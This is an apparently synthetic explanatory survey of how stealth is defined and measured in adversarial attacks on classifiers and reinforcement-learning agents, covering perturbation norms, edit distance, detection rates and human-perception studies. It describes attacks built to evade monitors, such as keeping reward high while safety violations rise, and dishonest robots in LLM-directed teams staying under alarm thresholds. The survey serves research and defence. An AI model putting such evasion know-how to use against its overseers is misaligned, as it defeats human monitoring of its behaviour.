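# How stealth is defined and measured in adversarial attacks on supervised learning and reinforcement learning

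## What an attack is and who might notice it

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to the data that the system learns from or acts on, intended to make it err. The data can be a photograph, a sensor reading or the reward signal from which a robot learns. Researchers call an attack stealthy when it goes unnoticed, but they disagree on who would have to notice it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) observes that in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, stealth usually means that people cannot see the change in the input. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the paper also takes stealth to mean that the attack does not reduce the agent's reward.

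An attack can have one of these properties without the other. It can keep the reward high while distorting the sensor readings so crudely that anyone who looked at them would notice, or it can change the readings too slightly for a person to notice and still ruin the agent's performance. Readers can't tell from the word "stealthy" in a paper's abstract which of the two properties the experiments tested.

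### Classifiers and agents

The victim is the model or agent under attack. In the simplest case, it is a classifier. A developer collects labeled examples, such as photographs marked "panda" or "cat", and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on photographs not used in training and measures its accuracy, which is the share it labels correctly. If the accuracy is high enough, the developer deploys the model on new, unlabeled photographs.

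A reinforcement-learning agent takes actions that change what it faces next. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. At step *t* the environment is in state *s*ₜ, the agent takes action *a*ₜ and receives reward *r*ₜ, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the environment got there.

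The agent's policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. Its return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return, which is the return averaged over all chance events. In some problems the environment also emits a safety cost, which counts violations of a safety constraint, and the agent must maximize expected return while keeping the expected cost below a threshold.

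An agent rarely sees the whole state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a speed reading, and most of the research surveyed in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models it that way. An attacker can therefore change what the agent observes without changing the true state. For example, falsifying a car's position reading doesn't change where the car is, but the policy responds to the false position.

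### When the attacker acts, and on what

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a test-time attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In a training-time attack, or poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts what the model learns from, and the damage shows later. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages. The attacker plants a behaviour during training and later sets it off by putting a chosen trigger into the input.

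The observers an attack must evade depend on whether it happens during training or at test time. An observer is anyone or anything that might notice the attack: a person, an automated detector, the learner itself or someone who monitors its performance. Poisoned data must pass any checks the developer runs on the training set, and the resulting model must pass the tests before deployment. A test-time attack only has to evade observers that monitor the system in use.

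Definitions of stealth in this field concern attacks on four kinds of data. The most familiar target is the input to a classifier or the observation of an agent. The difference between the original and the altered version is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by a chosen distance, is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the standard formula, which defines an adversarial example as an input *x*′ whose distance from a normal input *x* is less than ε and which the model labels wrongly. This formula makes a kind of stealth part of the definition of an attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake,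 whether or not it resembles another input.

An attacker may instead change the action by intercepting the command between the agent and its motors. Russo and Proutiere (2021) analyse this case in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. The victim chooses one action, the environment carries out another, and the victim cannot measure the swap. They also assume that the victim computes its reward from the state and the action it *chose*, so it cannot use the reward to detect the swap.

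A third target is the reward. An agent trained on false rewards learns to prefer the wrong behaviour, even if all its observations were true. The last target is the training data of a supervised model. The attacker may insert or modify examples or, with enough access, change their labels.

### False alarms and detections

Two rates describe how well an automated observer detects attacks. The false alarm rate is how often it reports an attack when there is none, and the detection rate is how often it reports an attack when there is one. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed attack a type II error.

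Suppose a detector checks 10,000 inputs, and an attacker has altered 100 of them. It raises an alarm on 99 of the 9,900 normal inputs, a false alarm rate of 1%, and on 90 of the altered ones, a detection rate of 90%. This is a good detector, yet 99 of its 189 alarms are false because normal inputs are much more common than altered ones.

Now suppose the attacker finds another way to alter inputs, and the detector flags only one of the new hundred. The detection rate falls to 1%, the same as the false alarm rate, so an alarm no longer gives any evidence of an attack. The baseline for a detection rate is therefore the false alarm rate, not zero. A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that raises an alarm on every input catches every attack but cannot tell an attack from normal operation.

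*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) studies dishonest members in teams of robots directed by language models. It defines a dishonest robot as stealthy if the expected number of alarms against it over an episode exceeds the expected number for honest behaviour by at most a fixed amount.

### Four questions

"Stealthy" becomes a definition when four questions have answers: who looks, at what data, compared with what, and with what tolerance.

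Papers differ most visibly on who might notice an attack. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of research on adversarial examples, defines the observer mathematically as a "distinguisher" that assigns each input a 0 or a 1. *SEAL* (2026), on attacks against language-model agents, gives separate arguments for stealth against human inspection and stealth against machine detection. Specifying a human observer is still not enough, because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, whether someone sees a difference depends on how long they have and whether they want to find one. Some people are on the attacker's side. In Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match, the viewers happily accept a cropped picture, and the pirate only needs to get past the automatic copyright filter.

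The observer may see only a small part of the data the attacker changed. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, the detector can examine a robot's report only if an honest neighbour uses part of a limited budget to measure the same thing again. Most false reports could then go unexamined, so the attack is stealthy partly because each check uses up some of that budget.

Papers most easily leave out what an observer would compare the altered input with. According to Russo and Proutiere, the literature has usually defined stealth as closeness between the altered signal and the true one. They object that this definition helps only when the victim has a reference signal to compare with, which it may not. Closeness also ignores how the process evolves, since small changes at each step can add up to a sequence that the environment would hardly ever produce. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two standards that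 papers often conflate. An *indistinguishable* perturbation must go unnoticed even when the altered input is shown next to the original, while a *non-suspicious* input only has to look real, and an attacker can make it from scratch.

Finally, tolerance is a number or a rule. Liu and colleagues allow no fall in expected return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the idea to teams of agents and allows a fall up to a stated limit.

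Two attacks show how the answers differ. In the first, which Borji uses as an illustration, small pixel changes to a photograph of a giant panda cause a neural network to mislabel it. In the second, from experiments by Liu and colleagues, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a safety cost when it crosses them or breaks a speed limit. The attacker perturbs the car's observations within a small budget, choosing the false readings that lead the policy towards the highest reward.

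| | Altered panda photograph | Attack on the simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | A person | The agent, or someone who monitors its task performance |
| At what data? | The photograph | The return |
| Compared with what? | The original photograph | The same policy's expected return without an attack |
| With what tolerance? | No visible difference; in practice, a budget on the pixel changes | No fall; any rise passes |

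Comparison with the original is a weak point for the photograph, because a person who sees only the altered version could miss changes that would be obvious side by side. The budget is also only a proxy for what people see, and experiments on human perception have tested how good a proxy it is.

Without an attack, the car's average return was 560.86 and its average safety cost was 0.16. Under attack, the return rose to 625.12 and the safety cost to 184.08. This attack is stealthy by the definition in the table, but anyone who read the safety cost would have noticed it immediately. Someone watching the return for changes in either direction would probably have noticed it too, since the return rose by about 64 points and its standard deviation without an attack was about 1. Whether the attack is stealthy therefore depends on which signal the observer reads and which direction of change counts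 as suspicious.

The same kinds of observer appear in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Some observers in supervised learning watch performance, and Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is usually detectable from its accuracy and similar metrics. Some work in reinforcement learning limits how much an attack may change an observation, much as image attacks limit changes to pixels. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures stealth in both ways. It reports the largest change to any single component of an observation, and also the F1 score (a combined measure of how many attacks a detector catches and how many of its alarms are correct) of a detector that looks for abnormal actions. One of the rival attacks in that comparison controls an agent's actions directly and perturbs no observation,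 so its stealth could be measured only with the detector.

### Why an attacker wants to go unnoticed

Detection matters to an attacker because it lets the defender respond. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe a defence in which a detector looks for anomalies and an alarm triggers a security escalation or another contingency plan. They compare this with ordinary computer security, where intrusion detection exists so that defenders can respond. They argue that such a defence is needed because training a policy to withstand perturbations can work against small ones but fail against large ones. Detection may therefore be a greater obstacle than the policy's robustness to an attacker who can make large perturbations.

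Liu and colleagues reason similarly about which signal an attacker should protect. Speed, acceleration and distance to the goal are easy to monitor continuously, so a sharp loss of performance could warn the agent early. Safety violations can be rare events that are detected only when the car has hit something. An attacker who keeps the return up while letting the safety cost rise therefore hides the attack from an observer monitoring performance, who could otherwise have intervened in time.

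Researchers disagree about how much stealth an attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to use indistinguishable perturbations and found no compelling case. They grant that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can stay useful for longer before someone detects it. But an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Borji adds that often nobody is looking, because a system that verifies millions of faces exists so that no person has to inspect them.

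These objections apply to imperceptibility as a general requirement, but mostly not to other kinds of stealth. The face-verification system may have no human observer and still run an automated detector on every image. The need for stealth also depends on how long an attack must keep working. An attacker who needs only one failure can accept being detected a minute later, but an attack that must work for weeks has to evade every observer who could stop it during that time.

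## Stealth as a small change to the data

The most common definition calls a change to the data stealthy if its size, measured by a chosen distance, stays within the perturbation budget ε. A computer can calculate this distance almost instantly, whereas finding out whether anyone notices the change takes an experiment. The definition does not mention an observer, but each distance suits only some observers, so choosing one means assuming who is looking and what they would notice.

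Researchers use distances in two ways. Some fix a maximum distance ε and search for the most damaging change within it, which makes every attack in the experiment equally stealthy by definition. Others fix the damage, such as a wrong label, then search for the smallest change that causes it and report the size of that change.

The budget also serves to keep the correct answer the same. The altered panda photograph still shows a panda, so any other label is wrong. Borji proposes stating this requirement directly, by defining an adversarial example as any altered input that keeps its true label and makes the model answer wrongly, whether or not anyone can see the alteration. A budget is meant to ensure both that the correct answer stays the same and that nobody notices the alteration, but a small distance guarantees neither.

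### The 0-, 2- and infinity-norms

Most budgets use a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single number for their size. Write the perturbation as δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry for each value in the data. Three norms are common:

- ‖δ‖₀ is the number of entries that are not zero.
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.

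Strictly speaking, the 0-norm is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, one possible change is to shift every value by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 levels. Another is to turn a single black pixel white.

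| | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | 150,528 | 3 |
| 2-norm | (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 | √3 ≈ 1.7 |
| Infinity-norm | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1 |

The white pixel is about 32 times as large a change as the overall shift in the infinity-norm, but only one-seventh as large in the 2-norm. An infinity-norm budget of 0.05 would allow the overall shift and forbid the white pixel, while a 2-norm budget of 2 would do the opposite. The phrase "small perturbations" therefore means very little in a paper that doesn't name the norm.

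The three norms are related by ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √‖δ‖₀ × ‖δ‖∞. If only the infinity-norm is limited, the largest possible 2-norm grows with the size of the image, doubling when the width and height both double.

Each norm fits a different observer. The infinity-norm suits an observer who applies a threshold to each value separately and ignores how many values change. The 2-norm suits one who responds to the total change, wherever it occurs. The 0-norm suits an auditor who checks a few values at random and recognises any alteration, however slight. All three assume that the observer has the original for comparison and treats every value alike. Experiments on human vision confirm that people do not look at pictures that way.

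### Text and tables

Letters can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as pixels can, so for text, researchers often replace the norm with edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "pick" to "plck" takes one edit, and changing "mug" to "rnug", which looks much the same in many typefaces, takes two.

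*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses edit distance for attacks on robots that follow written instructions. The victims are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The attacker is a language model that rewrites the instruction with up to four calls to editing tools and at most 200 character edits. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the attacks lowered the average success rate of six victim models from 93.9% to 73.3%. The attacks used 13 edits on average when the aim was to make the task fail, and 122 when it was to make the robot take unnecessary steps.

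For short instructions, 200 edits is a very loose limit. "Put the bowl on the plate" has 25 characters, so an attacker could replace it with any text of up to 200 characters and stay within the limit. The average number of edits is more informative here than the limit.

Edit distance measures stealth from the viewpoint of an observer who knows the original instruction and counts the characters that differ. Someone who reads only the altered version might notice "plck", which is one edit away, but miss a well-written extra clause of sixty characters. Changing "on the cabinet" to "in the cabinet" also takes one edit, but it changes the task, so a robot that obeys the new instruction has made no mistake.

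Wu and colleagues report the number of tool calls as a second measure of stealth. Their trained attacker made 21.1% fewer calls and 54.7% fewer edits than the language model GPT-5 mini, which used the same tools without being trained for the attack. But the attacker calls its tools before the robot receives anything, so the number of calls measures the attacker's effort, not what an observer could see. The experiments did not test whether a person or a detector would notice the edited instructions.

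Tables raise a different problem, because their columns are not interchangeable. On a loan application, a false income is more likely to attract attention than a false number of pets. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore multiply the change in each column by a weight before taking the norm:

*d*(δ) = ‖(*v*₁δ₁, …, *v*ₙδₙ)‖

The weight *v*ᵢ represents how likely an expert is to check column *i*. Suppose the income and pets columns both run from 0 to 1 and have weights 0.9 and 0.1. Changing income by 0.1 then gives a distance of 0.09. Changing pets by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.05, so it counts as less perceptible even though the change is five times as large.

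Ballet and colleagues specified the observer as a bank's expert, who looks hardest at the columns that matter most for the decision. They did not ask any experts, but set each column's weight from its correlation with the outcome in the data. On four credit datasets, they compared their attack with DeepFool, a method from image research that looks for the smallest unweighted change. Their changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by the ordinary 2-norm, but smaller by the weighted distance, which their attack was designed to minimise.

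Ballet and colleagues also compare their perturbations with the natural spacing of the data, which gives the distance a meaningful unit. On three of the datasets, the weighted change was on average 77% smaller than the weighted distance from an application to its nearest neighbour. On the fourth, a set of Australian credit applications, it was about four times the nearest-neighbour distance. Their experiments treat whole-number columns as continuous, so an attack could produce an applicant with 1.4 dependants, a change that would be small in distance but that any reader would find odd.

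### How often the attacker acts

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a new observation at every step, so a budget must also cover perturbations across steps. A per-step budget requires ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step *t* but lets the attacker perturb every observation. A per-episode budget limits the total change across the episode. The simplest kind caps the number of steps at which the attacker changes anything, which works like a 0-norm over time.

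In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) introduced a cap on the number of observations an attacker can alter, because they expected altering every one to be easier to detect. Their attacker acts only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. In the video game Pong, this happens when the ball is close to the paddle and a wrong move would lose a point. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. The attack also changed each pixel by at most 0.007 (an infinity-norm limit), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

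Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of altered steps much further. They argue that an attack on supervised learning must be invisible to people, and that an attack on an agent must also be rare, or the agent will detect and correct the false inputs. One altered step was enough to make a simulated racing car crash or lose control, whereas the method of Lin and colleagues needed about 80 of 400 steps. Two were enough in the Atari games Pong and Breakout, and between one and five in four simulated robot tasks. But Sun and colleagues do not report the size of the perturbation at each step, so their results do not show how conspicuous each one is.

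Neither paper tests an agent that tries to detect the attack. Both assume that the risk of discovery grows with the number of altered steps, which is true if the observer makes spot checks. Suppose a monitor checks each step with probability 1% and recognises any false observation it checks. An attack on 100 steps then escapes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and an attack on one step with probability 99%. A monitor that checks every step catches both. Acting rarely could even make an attack more conspicuous to an observer who compares each reading with the one before, because a jump that lasts one step stands out, while a constant sensor error may look like poor calibration.

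*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) counts both the pixels and the frames that an attack changes. On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames per game, about 1% of the frames, reduced one agent's average score from 224 to 13.7. The paper describes attacks this limited as practically imperceptible, but the chosen pixel could change by its full range, even from black to white.

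This is the opposite of the choice that Lin and colleagues made. Both used frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so their limits are easy to compare:

| Largest change allowed in one frame | Lin and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (0-norm) | 7,056 | 1 |
| 2-norm | 0.59 | 1 |
| Infinity-norm | 0.007 | 1 |

The one-pixel attack changes thousands of times fewer pixels, but its change is about 140 times larger in the infinity-norm. An observer looking for a bright dot would catch it more easily, while one checking a few random pixels would almost certainly miss it.

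The share of frames attacked also depends on the length of the game, which the attack itself affects. Qu and colleagues found that games became shorter as they attacked more frames, because the agent lost its lives sooner. Six altered frames are 1% of a long game but a larger share of a short one, so a paper should report the count as well as the percentage.

### Which parts of the state change

A robot's observation combines different kinds of quantities, such as heights, angles and speeds. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers usually choose the infinity-norm for images and often prefer the 2-norm for physical states. Either norm applies a single limit, ε, to quantities measured in different units. In their experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, ε is 0.025. Unless the developer rescales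 the readings first, that allows an error of 2.5 centimetres in body height and about 1.4 degrees in a joint angle. There is no reason to expect an observer to find these errors equally noticeable.

Their attack, STAR, concentrates on the most important parts of the state. A neural network marks each feature as critical or redundant, and the attack changes critical features by βε and redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.75, critical features change by three quarters of the budget and redundant ones by one quarter. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement in stealth because it reduces unnecessary changes. However, the redundant features still change, so the attack reduces the average change but not the number of features altered. The paper does not report what share of the features the network marks as critical, or test whether the attack is harder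 to detect.

Attacks with the same budget can do very different amounts of harm. At ε = 0.025, STAR reduced the robot's average reward per step by 33.9%, compared with 28.4% for the strongest rival method. In an earlier demonstration with a wheeled robot, spreading a perturbation evenly over all the robot's readings barely affected its route, while concentrating the same budget on the readings from straight ahead kept it from reaching its goal.

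Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem that they interpret as showing that a successful attack must be stealthy. The theorem sets an upper limit on a quantity based on the sum, over all actions, of the changes in probability caused by the attack. This sum is always zero, because the action probabilities add up to 1 both with and without the attack. The condition therefore holds for every attack, however large, and does not support their conclusion.

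STAR and the attack on loan applications rest on opposite assumptions about the observer. Ballet and colleagues steer changes to loan applications away from the most important features because an expert will check those, whereas Zhang and colleagues steer STAR's changes towards the most important features because the robot depends on them. Concentrating the changes is stealthier only if the observer monitors all the sensors equally or responds to the total disturbance. An engineer who watches the front legs closely, because they keep the robot balanced, could find STAR easier to notice than an evenly spread attack.

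### Changes to actions and policies

When the attacker alters actions instead of observations, a norm can still measure the change if the actions are numbers. If a car's steering command runs from −1 to 1, changing 0.10 to 0.15 is a perturbation of 0.05. Actions such as "left" and "fire" have no numerical distance between them, so a researcher can instead count the altered actions, or compare how often each action occurs with and without the attack. Both approaches assume an observer who knows what the victim would normally do and can see what it actually does. The victim may lack that information, as in the attacks on the control channel that Russo and Proutiere analyse.

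Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, apply a budget to the behaviour of another agent. The attacker leaves the victim's observations and actions alone and takes partial control of an opponent or partner in the same environment. At each step, the other agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

π(*a*|*s*) = (1 − ε) π_normal(*a*|*s*) + ε π_attack(*a*|*s*)

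The attacker has no influence when ε is 0 and full control when ε is 1. Suppose the agent normally goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the attacker always wants it to go right. With ε = 0.2, the probability of going right rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. The total variation distance between the original and attacked policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0.18 here and can never exceed ε.

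This budget resembles a limit on the number of attacked steps, since the attacker acts on about a fifth of the steps when ε is 0.2. But the attacked steps are random, whereas Lin and colleagues let the attacker choose the most damaging ones. The paper introduces ε to describe resistance, as when a hijacker gains only partial control, and then treats it as a setting that trades damage for stealth. It therefore uses the same number to represent both the attacker's capability and how noticeable the attack would be.

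They assume an observer who watches the scene and knows how it normally looks, but often can't see the agents' private actions and rewards. They point out that earlier attacks with full control made the agent behave so oddly that a still image could reveal the attack. To connect ε with what the observer sees, they prove that the distribution of states, meaning how often each situation occurs, changes by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They measure this change as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2.

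For realistic values, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and ε = 0.2, the formula gives a limit of 39.6, which excludes nothing because the maximum is 2. The limit restricts the attack only when ε is below about 0.01. Here too, small changes at each step can add up over a long episode.

Experiments provide better evidence. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between robots, an attack at ε = 0.2 changed the distribution of states much less than an attack under full control that won equally often. In recordings from a separate comparison of ε = 0.3, 0.7 and 1, the behaviour at lower values looks closer to normal, though viewers were not asked to pick out the attacked matches. The change in the distribution of states is still stronger evidence of stealth than the size of the budget, because it measures a change in what an observer would see. A norm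 on observations would have recorded a perturbation of zero even under full control, because every observation the victim received was genuine.

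## Changes that people cannot see

In experiments on human perception, the share of altered pictures that people detected ranges from about 4% to more than 90%. The attacks differed, but so did the questions, because "imperceptible" can refer to three separate claims:

- A person who compares the altered picture with the original sees no difference.
- A person who sees only the altered picture finds no sign of tampering.
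- A person gives the altered picture the same label as the original.

Four changes to a photograph of a panda show how these claims come apart:

| Change | Matches the original? | Looks untouched on its own? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slightly warmer colours | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bright sticker on the forehead | No | No | Yes |
| The panda expertly replaced by a cat | No | Yes | No |

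The strongest claim is that people cannot tell the altered picture from the original, which Gilmer and colleagues call "indistinguishable". People who cannot tell the two apart will find the altered picture no more suspicious than the original and will give it the same label. A picture that only looks untouched, which they call "non-suspicious", can differ visibly from the original and can even show a different animal. Borji requires only that people give the altered picture the same label as the original.

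Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people to categorise altered thumbnails. They found that two thumbnails at the same distance from the original could receive different labels, whether distance was measured by the 0-norm, the 2-norm or the infinity-norm. A budget set in one of these norms can therefore allow some changes that preserve the correct label and others of the same size that do not. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, point out that this experiment does not measure what people notice, because people see small changes in a normal-sized picture well before the changes are large enough to make them label it differently.

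### The just-noticeable difference

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person notices. Sen and colleagues measured it to test whether any norm at all can describe human perception. They considered the whole family of p-norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With *p* = 2 this is the 2-norm, and as *p* grows it approaches the infinity-norm. The hypothesis being tested was that one value of *p* works for every picture, meaning that each picture has its own threshold and people notice a change exactly when the change's *p*-norm reaches that threshold.

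Nobody can test every *p* separately, so Sen and colleagues designed changes that let them test all of them at once. They chose *s* colour values in a picture and moved each by the same number of brightness levels, *a*. They raised values below 128 and lowered the others, so none could leave the permitted range. The p-norm of such a change is *a* × *s*^(1/p). If two changes alter the same number of values, then for any *p* their norms differ only if *a* differs. People should therefore notice both changes at the same *a*, whichever *p* is correct.

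Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with ten kinds of change. The right arrow key made the change one step stronger, and the left one undid a step. Participants submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could see again by going all the way back. In four extra trials that checked attention, the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

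The decisive comparison used two changes to the cat photograph, each altering 288 red values out of 268,203 colour values. One altered values scattered at random, and the other altered values around the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at *a* = 62 and the change around the eyes at *a* = 37. So for every value of *p*, the p-norm at which the median participant noticed the change was about 1.7 times (62/37) as large for the scattered change as for the change around the eyes. If people noticed both changes at the same scale, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 100,000 experiments.

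The 0-norm, which counts the changed values, is 288 for both changes at every value of *a*. An observer who responded to the 0-norm would therefore notice both changes at every strength or at none, but the participants noticed each change only once it was strong enough.

Other comparisons suggest that the norms don't capture how the altered values are arranged. On the panda photograph, the median participant noticed changes to 288 red values, each in a different pixel, at *a* = 57.5. When the 288 values were the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels, the median fell to 31. Altering more values could even make a change harder to see. People noticed a change to a central square of the photograph at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

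These results show that no p-norm threshold separates visible changes from invisible ones. A cautious budget could still be small enough that nobody would notice any change it allows. A common budget for image attacks, 8/255 in the infinity-norm, is not that small, since the median participant noticed the square at 6/255. Among the distances that Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm fitted people's judgements best, though still with a lot of variation. Few researchers seem to have chosen their norm for how well it fits people's judgements. Of the 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel p-norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

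### SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers have long looked for distances that match perception better than norms do. In 2004, Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index, or SSIM, to measure how much compression damages a picture. It compares two pictures in small windows and multiplies three terms:

(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) × (σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

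Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when the other numbers are near zero. The terms compare brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1. Slightly brightening a whole window affects only the brightness term, while noise also lowers the structure term.

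Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It compares how a neural network trained to classify images responds to the two pictures. At each layer, the method records the network's activations and rescales them so that no pixel or layer dominates through its size. The LPIPS distance is the 2-norm of the difference between the two sets of activations. Two pictures are close if the network responds to them in nearly the same way at every layer, even if many of their pixels differ.

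*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested whether LPIPS predicts when people notice adversarial changes to an image. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same or different. The experiment covered seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and slight warping, at three strengths each, and collected about 14,000 judgements. When the two pictures were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

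The average LPIPS distance of an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of its pairs that people called different, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. SSIM and the 2-norm correlated less strongly. Attacks with a higher average LPIPS distance are therefore usually easier to see, which makes LPIPS useful for comparing attacks. But because each point in the correlation is an average over many pictures, it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether a person would notice the change in one particular picture.

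Sen and colleagues had applied a stricter test, which requires all just-noticeable changes to a picture to lie at the same distance from it. SSIM failed, and so did a distance based on the last hidden layer of a network. For the macaw picture, the median network distance was 1.8 for one just-noticeable change and 13.6 for another. LPIPS uses many layers, so this result does not refute it, but a high correlation between averages would not be enough to pass such a test.

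### A tolerance for human ratings

Some attacks have no pixel budget at all. They may recolour a wall, for example, or redraw the picture with an image generator, and researchers call them unrestricted. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a definition of success for these attacks that relies on human judgement. The model must label the original correctly and the altered picture wrongly, and people must still give the altered picture its original label. The altered picture must also be imperceptible within a tolerance Δ:

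|E[*R*(*x*′)] − E[*R*(*x*)]| ≤ Δ

*R* is a person's rating of a single picture, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and E is the average. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2, based on how much the average rating of genuine pictures varied between simulated samples of participants.

This definition covers all four questions about a claim of stealth. The observer is a person who sees one picture without its original and compares it with genuine pictures from the same source. The tolerance is 0.2 points. An altered picture only has to look as genuine as the source material, so if the source is full of old, badly lit snapshots, an altered picture with the same flaws can pass.

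Testing such a definition takes an unusual kind of statistics. Most studies look for a significant difference, meaning one that chance would rarely produce. A non-significant result does not show that people cannot tell the pictures apart, because an attacker could make any attack look stealthy by testing it on very few people. Suppose a study collects one judgement on each of 20 altered and 20 clean pictures, and people flag 8 of the altered ones (40%) and 5 of the clean ones (25%). The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few pictures the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to 44 points. The result is not significant, yet it is compatible with an attack that people notice easily. With 2,000 pictures of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 12 to 18 points, which would show that people can notice the attack.

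An equivalence test requires evidence that a change is imperceptible. It starts by assuming that the gap is larger than the tolerance, and rejects that assumption only if the data rule out so large a gap in both directions. With a tolerance of 5 points, the study of 20 pictures fails. A study with 2,000 pictures of each kind, in which people flagged 26% of the altered and 25% of the clean ones, would pass. This calculation assumes that every judgement is independent. Fazlija and colleagues had many ratings from each person, so they used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pictures.

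They applied the test to six published attacks, collecting more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. Each participant rated 50 genuine pictures and 50 produced by one of the attacks, plus six attention checks. Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited passed all the checks.

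None of the attacks came close to passing. In the table, a higher rating means that people thought the pictures more genuine:

| Attack | Method | Altered pictures | Genuine pictures | Gap | Attempts that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Image generator | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Image generator | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
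| DiffAttack | Image generator | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
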